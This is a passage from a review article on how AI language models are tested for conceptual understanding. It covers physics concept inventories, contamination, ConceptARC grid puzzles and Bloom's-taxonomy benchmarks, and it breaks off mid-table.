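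*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared two small OpenAI models in a simulated market. The older one, GPT-4.1-mini, described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135. The newer one, GPT-5-mini, carried one out more often, and in one of the five prompting conditions it described and carried out correct strategies at the same rate, 25.9%. The study calls this gap fully closed, but its table lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition, probably because the model described the right strategy in some cases and carried it out in others. Both rates are also low, so the newer model was better at acting on a strategy but still not good at finding one.

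## Chatbots taking concept tests written for students

Mancoridis and colleagues built their own tasks for testing models, while physics education researchers have mostly given chatbots the concept inventories that students take, with as few changes as possible. Chatbots now beat the average student on most of these tests. But researchers studied students to work out what the answers mean, and a chatbot may get a question right or wrong for reasons that no student would have.

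### The first attempts in 2023

A few months after ChatGPT came out, Kortemeyer gave it the Force Concept Inventory (*Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, 2023). ChatGPT could only read text, so he described the figures in words. It scored 18 out of 30, or 60%, the score at which Hestenes and Halloun thought students begin to use Newtonian ideas coherently. Several of its mistakes resembled students'. For example, it answered that a moving object pushed from the side goes off in the direction of the push, regardless of its earlier motion.

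West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, tested two versions of ChatGPT on the 23 FCI questions that he could put entirely into words. ChatGPT-3.5 got 15 right and ChatGPT-4 got 22. In a class West taught in 2018, 415 students took the full test at the end of the course, and their median score was 56%. West asked only whether ChatGPT behaved as if it understood physics, and declined to say whether it did.

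West also read the explanations and found that only 10 of ChatGPT-3.5's 23 were free of errors a physicist would not make, while eight were thoroughly confused. In one question, a steel ball swung in a circle on a rope is moving north when the rope breaks. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly wrote that the ball would continue along the tangent, but concluded that this meant east, and then chose the option in which the ball curves to the west. ChatGPT-4 answered that the ball would keep going north because of its inertia. Overall, 20 of ChatGPT-4's 23 explanations were entirely correct.

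### Fifty-four inventories in 35 languages

Later models could also read images. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o screenshots of the questions as students would see them on paper. They used 54 inventories on subjects from mechanics to quantum physics, in every language they could find, 35 in all. They submitted each question three times and collected 14,022 answers.

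GPT-4o averaged 71% on the English versions. It did best in thermodynamics (85%) and astronomy (80%), and worst in laboratory skills (35%). Its scores on individual inventories ranged from 27%, on a test about mirrors and lenses, to 97%.

Kortemeyer and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with published averages for undergraduates who had finished a relevant course. GPT-4o did better in 69% of the comparisons, and better on average in every subject except laboratory skills. However, the designers of these inventories aim for questions that about half of students get right, so, as Kortemeyer and colleagues point out, beating the average student means little more than scoring above 50%.

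GPT-4o scored 81% on questions without an image, 79% on questions with an unnecessary image, and only 49% on questions that required interpreting an image. Questions that depend on an image may also involve harder physics, so misreading images may not explain the whole drop.

The question about the ball on the rope allows a more direct comparison. In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the question with its original picture, and it answered incorrectly in all five English attempts. The older ChatGPT-4 had correctly answered West's text-only version. GPT-4o got every question without a picture right in all five attempts, but a teacher who saw only its answer about the ball might conclude that it had not grasped Newton's first law.

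GPT-4o's scores on the Force Concept Inventory also varied by language, from 74% in Portuguese to 20% in Punjabi, which is chance level. Babayeva and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the inventory into 53 languages, including Punjabi, and answer the questions as typed text with any pictures attached. In every language, it got at least eight of the ten questions without pictures right. Its average on the whole test was 75%, against 77% in English. The low score in Punjabi was therefore probably due mostly to trouble reading Punjabi script in a screenshot, although GPT-4o may also have found its own translations easier than the official ones.

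### Questions the models may have seen before

The Force Concept Inventory dates from 1992, and researchers have written about it ever since. Test questions or their answers may therefore be in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and would get a share u of the others right. Its score will be

s = m + (1 − m)u.

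If u is 60% and m is 30%, the model scores 72%. Nobody can tell from the 72% alone how much of it comes from memory.

To look for signs of contamination, Kortemeyer changed the scenario and the order of the options in one question, and ChatGPT still got it right. West found that Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages used to train models, had not indexed the websites he knew of that might hold solutions. Kortemeyer and colleagues note that the literature usually keeps answer keys apart from the questions. None of this rules out contamination, because articles about the inventory discuss particular questions and their answers, as Hestenes and colleagues did with the question about the truck and the car.

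GPT-4o's failures on questions with pictures are better evidence that it hadn't memorised the whole answer key, because if it had, it would have got the question about the rope right. But it might still have memorised the answers to the questions it got right.

Using a new test avoids most of the problem. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) used the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory from the University of Trento, which had not appeared online when the models took it. Its 21 multiple-choice questions are about how motion looks to moving observers, which is Galileo's relativity rather than Einstein's. The researchers showed each question 30 times to each of three models, as a screenshot of an English translation, and collected 1,890 responses in December 2025 and January 2026. At Trento, 267 first-year physics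 students had also taken the test.

| Test-taker | Average score | Questions right in every run | Questions with a success rate below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73.3% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on high | 85.9% | 11 | 2 |
| Students | 61.5% | – | 7 |

The main comparison was uneven because the Gemini models reasoned at length before answering and GPT-5.2 did not. Its reasoning was switched off because OpenAI does not let users set the level of randomness when reasoning is on. The row for GPT-5.2 with reasoning on gives a fairer comparison with the Gemini models.

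All the models did better than the average student on questions they had almost certainly never seen, so memorised answers cannot be the main reason they succeeded. Using new questions is only a partial control, because the physics is standard textbook material and the models had probably trained on many similar problems. But students also prepare with similar problems, and someone who understands a concept should be able to apply it to new questions. The control is weaker for models trained since January 2026, when a paper on the inventory appeared, because they may have seen material from it.

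### The right physics for the wrong picture

Tufino and colleagues had each model describe the picture, then reason about the physics, then choose an answer. They marked each step separately, so they could distinguish misread pictures from mistakes in physics and from answers that didn't follow from the reasoning. Most errors were misread pictures, including all of Gemini 3 Flash's.

In one question, Roberto is sitting on a bridge, Alice passes by on a boat, and a drone flies straight across the river. Test-takers have to say whether the drone moves faster relative to Alice than relative to Roberto. It does, because Alice sees the drone move backwards as well as across the river. If the boat moves at 3 metres per second and the drone at 4, the drone's speed relative to Alice is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres per second. The speed relative to Alice is always larger than the drone's own speed, so the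 question can be answered without numbers.

About 84% of the students answered this question correctly, but GPT-5.2 got it wrong in all 30 runs. Each time, it answered that the speeds were needed, because it misread the drawing as showing the drone flying partly along the river. That answer would have been correct for such a path, since a drone flying in the same direction as the boat might look slower to Alice. Turning on reasoning raised the model's success rate to only 13%.

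GPT-5.2's errors about a pendulum in free fall were mistakes in physics. The pendulum has a rigid rod, and the weight at its end moves in a circle at a steady speed because the rod pulls it inwards. GPT-5.2 chose the circle in 60% of runs. In the other runs, it wrote that the circular motion could not continue and the weight would move in a straight line, then chose a parabola as the closest option. With reasoning on, it answered correctly every time.

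A right answer can also be misleading. In a question about the surface of a liquid on a frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash described the drawing wrongly in 23 of 30 runs but chose the right answer in all of them, because its mistake concerned one of the wrong options. Tufino and colleagues judged only what the models wrote, which may not match whatever led them to their answers.

### One mistranslated word

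The first question on the test refers to a frame of reference fixed to a body, in Italian "solidale al corpo". The English translation used "comoving", a word with a more specialised meaning in Einstein's relativity. GPT-5.2 got this question wrong in 97% of runs, although 87% of the students got it right. When Tufino and colleagues replaced "comoving" with "attached", GPT-5.2 got it right in 80% of runs. Both Gemini models got it right every time with either word.

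They report only the scores for the reworded question. The original word would have lowered GPT-5.2's average only from 73% to about 70%, but it would have affected a diagnosis much more. Most of the trouble came from that single word, yet a teacher who read the original answers as a student's would have concluded that GPT-5.2 lacked one of the most basic ideas on the test.

The Force Concept Inventory could link wrong answers to misconceptions because students had been interviewed about their choices. No comparable work exists for language models, so anyone who wants to infer a misconception from a model's wrong answer should first check whether the model repeats the error when the question is reworded.

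The students at Trento did not see this translation, and English-speaking students might also have struggled with the word "comoving". Researchers are more likely to look for a flaw in the wording when a strong model fails an easy question than when it succeeds, so some of the other questions may have become easier in translation without anyone noticing.

### Whether the same questions are hard for students and models

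Some questions on the Force Concept Inventory are harder for women than for men of equal ability, which is called differential item functioning. Testers can look for it between students and chatbots too, usually by matching them on their total scores. Suppose 100 students and 100 chatbots take a test. Of the students, 80 have a low total score and 20 a high one, and for the chatbots it is the other way round. They get two of the questions right at these rates:

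| Question | Group | Low scorers | High scorers | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In words | Students | 50% | 80% | 56% |
| In words | Chatbots | 50% | 80% | 74% |
| With a picture | Students | 50% | 80% | 56% |
| With a picture | Chatbots | 20% | 50% | 44% |

On the question in words, the chatbots do better as a group only because more of them are high scorers. Students and chatbots with similar total scores do equally well, so the question favors neither group. On the question with a picture, the chatbots do worse among both low and high scorers. Among low scorers, the odds of a right answer are 50 to 50 for students and 20 to 80 for chatbots, so the students' odds are four times as high. Among high scorers, the odds are 80 to 20 for students and 50 to 50 for chatbots, so the students' odds are again four times as high.

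*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026) used this method to compare human learners with six chatbots on a high-school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. One aim was to find the questions most vulnerable to cheating with AI. The method assumes that the same total score means the same ability in both groups, which is a weakness when one group consists of chatbots. If chatbots lose most of their marks on pictures and students lose most of theirs on physics, a student and a chatbot with equal totals may not know the same amount of physics.

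The study by Tufino and colleagues tested only three models, too few for this analysis, but we can compare the students' and models' success rates on each question. The correlation between them is 0.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.19 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.23 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. With only 21 questions, none of these correlations can be distinguished from zero. The Gemini models also got so many questions right in every run that there was little variation to correlate. Students and models still differed sharply on some questions. For example, only 30% of students got the eleventh question right, while all three models got it right in every run.

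The models' wrong answers differed from the students' as well. GPT-5.2 missed six questions in at least 40% of its runs, and its most common wrong answer differed from the students' on all six. At least on this test, models now seem to make different kinds of errors from those that reminded Kortemeyer of beginners in 2023.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison, using more than 20 models and about 4,200 questions from medical licensing exams, English reading tests and the SAT, an American college admissions test. They fitted an item response model to the models' answers to estimate how hard each question was for the models as a group. Questions that were hard for people were often very easy for the models. The models' own guesses about difficulty matched the students' results somewhat better, but the average rank correlation was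 only 0.28.

According to Florida State University, ChatGPT sometimes reversed the usual pattern on a chemistry exam, getting every easier question wrong and every hard one right. Ken Hanson and Ben Sorenson used such differences to detect its answers with almost 100% accuracy. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) also proposes using item response theory to detect cheating with chatbots. Detection is possible because the statistical models describe how students of a given ability usually answer, and a chatbot's pattern of answers may not fit.

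### A catalogue of models' mistakes in software security

If students' misconceptions are a poor guide to models' errors, researchers could start from the models' own mistakes. Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) did this with five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*. They collected answers that had earned 60% of the marks or less, labelled the mistakes and grouped similar ones, refining the labels as they went, and identified 51 recurring patterns. They also paraphrased their multiple-choice questions to reduce the effect of contamination.

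In one pattern of error, models treated HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, as protection against cross-site scripting. In that attack, someone gets a website to deliver harmful code to its visitors, and encrypting the connection does not stop the code from reaching them. Answers from other models confused authentication (checking who a user is) with authorisation (deciding what that user may do).

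Siddiq and colleagues compared their list with published studies of students' misconceptions about security. Many patterns appeared in both, such as expecting too much of encryption or security tools. The researchers thought other mistakes, such as inventing a type of attack called "Distributed XSS", were uncommon in people. However, no students did the same tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how often students would have made each mistake.

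Siddiq and colleagues say their list is not a concept inventory. To build one, they would need to turn the patterns into wrong answer options and test whether models chose them consistently in new situations. Without that test, a stable misconception is hard to tell from a slip or an awkwardly worded answer. Some entries are also debatable. The list includes treating division by zero as a security vulnerability, but it is one if an attacker can use it to crash a server at will.

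### What repeated runs can replace

Running a model many times shows which of its errors are stable. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer about the drone 30 times, so chance cannot explain the error. Kortemeyer and colleagues found similar consistency in GPT-4o. When it got a question wrong in all three runs, it chose the same wrong option each time in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from random choice among four wrong options.

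As with PhysiCo, more runs do not make up for a small number of questions. If GPT-5.2's 630 responses were independent, the standard error of its 73.3% average would be 1.8 percentage points. Accounting for the variation in its scores between questions raises this to about 8 points.

The same problem affects the surprising result that Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly half of the gap comes from one question, which Pro got right in 13% of runs. Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it right every time in a later check with slightly different settings. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

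Repeated runs of one model also can't replace a class of students in the usual test statistics. Reliability coefficients and factor analysis both depend on differences between test-takers, but thirty runs of one model all have the same true score. The reliability coefficient is therefore zero, however stable the results are, and factor analysis can't be used to compare stronger and weaker test-takers because there are none.

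In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found little variety in models' answers when the same test was repeated. They had several models each take a test of 15 fraction problems 536 times and compared the results with those of 536 middle-school students. The students produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the share of runs that got each problem right had almost no correlation with the share of students who did (−0.06).

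Zhou and colleagues then told the models which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each imagined student had mastered. With randomly assigned skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 133 patterns, and the correlation for Gemini 3.0 Flash rose to 0.77. This is a marked improvement on 2023, when West asked ChatGPT-4 to answer like a student who had never studied physics and it kept giving the right answers. This method could help test-makers estimate how hard new questions are before students try them.

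But these answers show how well a model can imitate students with gaps in their knowledge, not what the model itself understands. To study how understanding differs among models, researchers need to test many models, and even these may vary less than the same number of students. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models' estimates of difficulty agreed more closely with one another than with the students' results.

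## ConceptARC, many puzzles on the same concept

ConceptARC is a set of grid puzzles that tests each concept in ten different ways. Unlike PhysiCo, it keeps the same format throughout. A solver that understands "above and below" should do well on all ten puzzles about it.

ConceptARC uses the format of ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 and PhysiCo also borrowed. The solver works out each puzzle's rule from a few demonstrations (pairs of input and output grids) and applies it to a new grid, called the test input. An answer counts only if every cell is right, so blind guessing almost never succeeds. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, such as what an object is, which of two groups is larger, and whether one shape contains another.

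Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, argue that solving one ARC puzzle is weak evidence of understanding, because a program may solve a counting puzzle without counting. They chose 16 concepts that recur in ARC and wrote ten puzzles for each by hand. Each puzzle has three test inputs, for a total of 480 test inputs. They kept the puzzles easy because many of Chollet's are difficult even for people.

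### Two puzzles about above and below

Here is one demonstration from each of two invented puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, where 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow and 5 for grey:

```
Puzzle 1
Input        Output
0 2 0 0      0 2 0 0
0 0 0 2      0 0 0 2
5 5 5 5      5 5 5 5
0 3 0 0      0 0 0 0

Puzzle 2
Input        Output
0 0 4 0      0 0 3 0
0 1 1 0      0 1 1 0
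0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 4 0 0      0 4 0 0
```

In the first puzzle, everything below the grey line disappears. In the second, yellow squares above the blue block turn green, and those below it stay yellow.

The first demonstration also fits the rule "delete green squares", which has nothing to do with position. If the test input again has green squares below the line and red ones above it, this rule gives the right answer. It fails only if a red square lies below the line or a green one above it. More demonstrations and test inputs would expose the shortcut only if they included such squares.

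Nothing disappears in the second puzzle, so a solver without the concept would need a new shortcut, such as recolouring whichever yellow square touches the blue block. If it had a 50% chance of finding a working shortcut for each puzzle, and those chances were independent, it would solve all ten puzzles about once in a thousand attempts. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, because some shortcuts work on several puzzles, but success on ten puzzles that share little except a concept is still much better evidence of understanding than success on one, or on ten versions of one with the objects moved around.

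In the first study, people and programs had three guesses at each test input. The 415 people averaged 91% across the concepts and at least 83% on each one. GPT-4, which received the grids as digits, averaged 19%. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that a version of GPT-4 that could see images did substantially worse than the text version.

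The program that won a 2020 ARC competition averaged 51%. It searched for combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations that reproduced the demonstrations, and Moskvichev and colleagues say its author had not designed it to capture concepts. It still solved 77% of the test inputs for "extend to boundary". A program can therefore solve most test inputs for one concept by searching a large enough set of operations.

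### Right answers from unintended rules

OpenAI's o3 slightly outscored people on ConceptARC in 2025, when each had a single attempt. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to state the rule as well as produce the output grid. People in the original study had also described their rules whenever they answered correctly. The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. Intended rules used the puzzle's concept, unintended rules fitted the demonstrations without using the concept, and incorrect rules did not fit the demonstrations.

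For one puzzle on above and below, o3's rule was to find the colour with the largest code number and spread it upwards over the other colour. The code numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule fitted only because the relevant colour happened to have the larger number in both demonstrations. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, where the task was to identify the shape at the bottom of the pile, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. This rule would have worked on all the puzzle's test inputs, so more test inputs of the same kind would not have exposed it.

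The table shows how often right answers came without the intended rule and how often wrong answers came with it. The last column combines right and wrong answers. All the models could write and run Python code.

| Test-taker | Grids shown as | Right answers | Right answers without the intended rule | Wrong answers with the intended rule | Intended rule, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | digits | 76% | 27% | 9% | 57% |
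| Claude Sonnet 4 | digits | 55% | 19% | 30% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | digits | 60% | 28% | 6% | 46% |
| o3 | images | 29% | 30% | 28% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | images | 7% | 39% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images | 6% | 21% | 20% | 24% |
| People | images | 73% | 9% | – | – |

The 9% for people leaves out the 19% of their right answers where the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used a shortcut in all of those, their figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, but the size of the difference is uncertain. People also saw colours instead of digits, so they could not have used the code numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take some of the same shortcuts.

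With images, o3 answered 29% of the test inputs correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could give a wrong answer despite having the right idea. Using images instead of digits lowered o3's rate of correct answers by 46 percentage points, but lowered the rate at which it stated the intended rule by only 17.

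With grids written as digits, o3 scored about 20 points higher than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule almost equally often. About four points of the gap in scores came from Claude giving correct grids in the wrong text format.

A model may not have used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues found that more than 90% of the stated rules matched the answer grids, which is reasonable evidence that the two are connected. But when the researchers ran 48 of the test inputs three times, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model that uses the concept on one attempt may therefore use a shortcut on the next.

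### A hundred puzzles for each concept

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set, released in November 2026, with 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts and ten test inputs per puzzle.

A program assembles each puzzle from a layout, which arranges the objects; a selector, which picks some of them; and an action, which changes the ones picked. One layout is a hollow yellow rectangle surrounded by small red squares. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the puzzle is about inside and outside. Replacing the selector with one that picks objects above a reference object makes it a puzzle about above and below. Reviewers checked every puzzle, and someone who had not been told the intended concepts identified the right one for 97%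 of them.

To let others reproduce their results, Mondorf and colleagues tested eight reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The models' average accuracy fell from 54% on the original puzzles to 31% on the new ones. The table shows results for the two best models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, on seven of the concepts.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B, original | Qwen3.5-27B, new | Gemma-4-31B, original | Gemma-4-31B, new |
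|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 98% | 83% | 96% | 80% |
| Complete shape | 79% | 77% | 70% | 71% |
| Above and below | 93% | 73% | 91% | 75% |
| Inside and outside | 80% | 58% | 84% | 61% |
| Order | 73% | 40% | 57% | 28% |
| Same and different | 96% | 36% | 84% | 44% |
| Count | 91% | 33% | 92% | 28% |
| All 16 concepts | 87% | 63% | 79% | 58% |

Mondorf and colleagues suspect contamination, because they judged the new puzzles to be no harder than the old ones. But accuracy on "complete shape" barely changed, and if the models had simply memorised the old set, we might expect them to do worse on every concept. The largest drops could also have other causes. In the original counting puzzles, the answer is usually a separate bar, while in the new ones the solver draws coloured stripes over the input grid. A model could count correctly and still put the stripes in the wrong place. Human solve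 rates would help show which set is harder, but the study reports none.

The ten test inputs also show how consistently a model applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test input for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%, so it got some right and others wrong on about 70% of the puzzles. If it had either fully grasped or missed each rule, the first two figures would both have been about 63%, its overall accuracy.

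Requiring ten right answers out of ten is a demanding standard, as it was in the Potemkin study's simulation, and here one misplaced cell makes an answer wrong. Qwen3.5-27B may therefore have understood more of the rules than its 23% score suggests. Faulty puzzles don't explain the low score, since at least one model solved all ten test inputs for 69% of the puzzles.

The study also looked for concepts inside the models. For each puzzle, the researchers tested whether the model's internal activity was more similar to its activity on a puzzle with the same label (action or concept) or on one with a different label. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where actions stood out most, the puzzle with the same action was more similar 73% of the time, and the puzzle with the same concept 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model's activity therefore depended more on whether it had to recolour or move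 something than on whether the puzzle was about inside or above. These results are correlations, so they don't show which patterns the model uses to solve puzzles.

### The strongest models on ARC puzzles

The leading closed models have almost solved the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. *Results*, the leaderboard of the competition organiser ARC Prize, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% each. The best program in the 2020 competition solved 21% of its hidden puzzles. The same three models score between 94% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on a private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

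In ARC-AGI-3, a solver has to discover the rules and goal of a small game by playing it. The three models score between 98% and 100%, but results depend heavily on how testers run the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower scores may partly reflect lost memory, which has little to do with understanding the game.

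There seem to be no published ConceptARC scores for these newest models. They would probably solve nearly all of its puzzles, but that would not show whether they used the intended concepts. Beger and colleagues ran a small experiment on this with GPT-5.2, replacing each digit in the grids with a symbol such as "!" or "?". The puzzles were otherwise the same, but the model's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They think GPT-5.2 had adapted to the usual digits by training on ARC puzzles. Strings of symbols might also be harder for it to read. Either way, part of its score depended on how the grids were written.

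### Five ways to use one rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea of the Potemkin benchmark to ARC. For each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. The five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly answered 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%.

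Part of this drop occurs because five tests give a model more chances to fail than one does. To check whether the variety of tests also mattered, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Giving it five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they gave it the same test five times. Without the task of making a new pair, these figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, testing different uses of a rule found few failures that repeating one test would have missed.

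They also looked at cases in which a model wrote a correct program but got another test wrong. Its answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time, which they describe as a potemkin-like failure. But a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program, so the figure was almost bound to be low. The more important figure is how often a model with a correct program makes such mistakes.

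On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. The researchers had checked that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle in the usual way, but they had not measured how many people would pass all five tests.

### Direction and distance in words

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, varied spatial concepts in ordinary language rather than in grids. They asked eight small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, about the direction, distance and boundaries between UK wards (small electoral areas).

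To test abstraction, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which concept a question was about. The training questions used some words for each concept, such as "north" and "south", and the test questions used others, such as "east" and "west". The classifier was right 80% to 83% of the time for the Llama and Qwen models, but only 22% to 29% for the three Mistral models. This suggests that the Llama and Qwen models' activity had something in common across different words for the same concept. The test doesn't show whether the models used that common activity when answering.

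The researchers also paired opposite questions, such as whether one ward is east of another and whether it is west. Guessing yes or no at random would get both right 25% of the time. Without step-by-step reasoning, no model did noticeably better than that. Qwen3-1.7B got 49% of single questions right but only 0.3% of pairs, as we would expect from a model that gives the same answer to almost every question.

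However, these scores are a poor measure of whether the models understand the concepts, because a person can understand "west" without knowing where Todmorden is. The distance questions had another problem, because the researchers counted two wards as close if they were less than about 48 km apart but did not tell the models this. Llama's answers suggested a limit of about 17 km, and using that limit instead raised its accuracy on yes-or-no distance questions by 7.6 points.

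The test of composition depends less on knowledge of geography. A compound question might ask whether one ward is both far from and west of another. A model that has correctly answered yes to each part needs no more geographical knowledge to answer the whole question. Radouane and colleagues looked only at compound questions whose parts a model had all answered correctly. Even the best model on this measure got 13% of the yes-or-no questions wrong.

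## Tests that sort questions by Bloom's levels

ConceptARC tests each concept in many ways but doesn't rank its puzzles by depth. Other researchers have sorted questions for language models by the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy to find out how deep a model's abilities go. If the levels ranked models' abilities by depth, scores should fall steadily from "remember" to "create". In the tests so far, scores mostly go up and down from level to level. Where they do fall steadily, the higher-level questions usually differ in some other way too.

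### Whether the levels build on one another in students

Bloom's group assumed that the levels form a cumulative hierarchy, which implies that anyone who passes a topic at one level should also pass it at every lower level. Maya's result conflicts with this assumption because she missed the "analyze" question on gravity but got the "evaluate" question right, although one question per level is weak evidence.

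Researchers with more data look at correlations. Suppose application depends on comprehension, analysis depends on application, and nothing else connects the three. The correlation between comprehension and analysis should then be the product of the other two:

r(comprehension, analysis) = r(comprehension, application) × r(application, analysis).

If neighbouring levels correlate at 0.7, levels two steps apart should correlate at 0.49. Peter Hill and Barry McGaw looked for this pattern in 1981, using students' scores from an earlier study. The pattern fitted the scores reasonably well only after they left out the lowest level, knowledge.

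In 2019 the psychologist Pooja Agarwal tested whether practising facts helps students answer higher-order questions. College students and sixth-graders practised with quizzes on either facts or higher-order questions, and later took a final test. Practising higher-order questions raised their scores on the higher-order part of the test, while practising facts did little. This counts against the idea that more work on Bloom's bottom level automatically improves performance on the higher ones. It doesn't show that facts are unnecessary, because all the students had studied the material.

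The 2001 revision of Bloom's taxonomy dropped the strict hierarchy. Krathwohl explained that the revised categories may overlap, since explaining an idea ("understand") can be more complex than carrying out a routine procedure ("apply"). *EduEval* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for models in education, criticises the taxonomy for assuming "rigid hierarchical progression", a criticism that fits the 1956 version better than the revised one. The benchmark uses its own six levels, the last of which is ethics.

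Teachers also disagree about which level a question belongs to. When Samuel Karpen and Adam Welch had pharmacy lecturers classify exam questions in 2016, agreement was poor, though merging the six levels into three improved it. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a question that seems to require analysis may require only recall from a student or a model that has seen a worked solution.

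### Which levels existing benchmarks cover

Thomas Huber and Christina Niklaus sorted widely used benchmarks by Bloom's levels in 2025. They found that language models generally did better at the lower levels. But the benchmarks at different levels also differed in subject, format and length, so this comparison can't show that Bloom's level caused the difference in scores.

Huber and Niklaus found that most benchmarks test "apply" and "analyze", with little at "remember" or "evaluate", according to *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026). *From Remembering to Metacognition* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports instead that most benchmarks concentrate on "remember" and "understand". Both teams found little that tests "create". They may have chosen different benchmarks or labeled similar questions differently.

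Many researchers now use language models for this labelling. Abootorabi and colleagues, for example, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash sort 1,080 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. The model put 66% of them at "analyze" and about 1% at "evaluate" and "create" combined. It is unclear how far to trust such figures, because few studies have systematically tested how well language models assign Bloom's levels to questions (*Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, 2026).

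### One bug at four levels

A fairer way to compare levels is to keep the underlying problem the same. In *BloomAPR*, Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025) tried this with automated program repair, in which a system must correct faulty code so that it passes a set of tests. They started with 217 bugs from Defects4J, a well-known collection of errors in real Java projects, and tested two repair systems, ChatRepair and CigaR. Both systems get a correction from a language model, run the tests, and try again if the correction fails.

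One of the bugs is in a function that turns text into a number and goes wrong on scientific notation, such as "1e0" (which means 1). Ma and colleagues presented bugs like this in four ways:

- Unchanged, exactly as in Defects4J.
- Renamed. The code works as before, but its functions and variables have new names. Some of these are ordinary words, and others are meaningless strings of characters.
- Rewritten. Anthropic's Claude wrote a short new program with the same kind of mistake.
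- Transplanted. The researchers used a model to put a bug with the same cause into a different real project.

In the first version of the study, the systems fixed up to 81.57% of the bugs at the "remember" level and up to 43.32% at the "apply" level. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) cites this drop as a sign that models can recall knowledge without being able to use it flexibly. But the "apply" bugs in that version were the renamed ones. When Ma and colleagues revised the study in 2026, they swapped two of the labels, so that the renamed bugs tested "understand" and the rewritten bugs tested "apply". With the new labels, scores fall from "remember" to "understand", then rise at "apply" to well above their "remember" level.

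The table gives the ranges from the revised version, which tested the two systems with six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The last column comes from a second experiment on 190 Python bugs from another benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. A fix counts if it passes the tests.

| Version of the bug | Level in 2025 | Level in 2026 | Fixed, Defects4J | Fixed, SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
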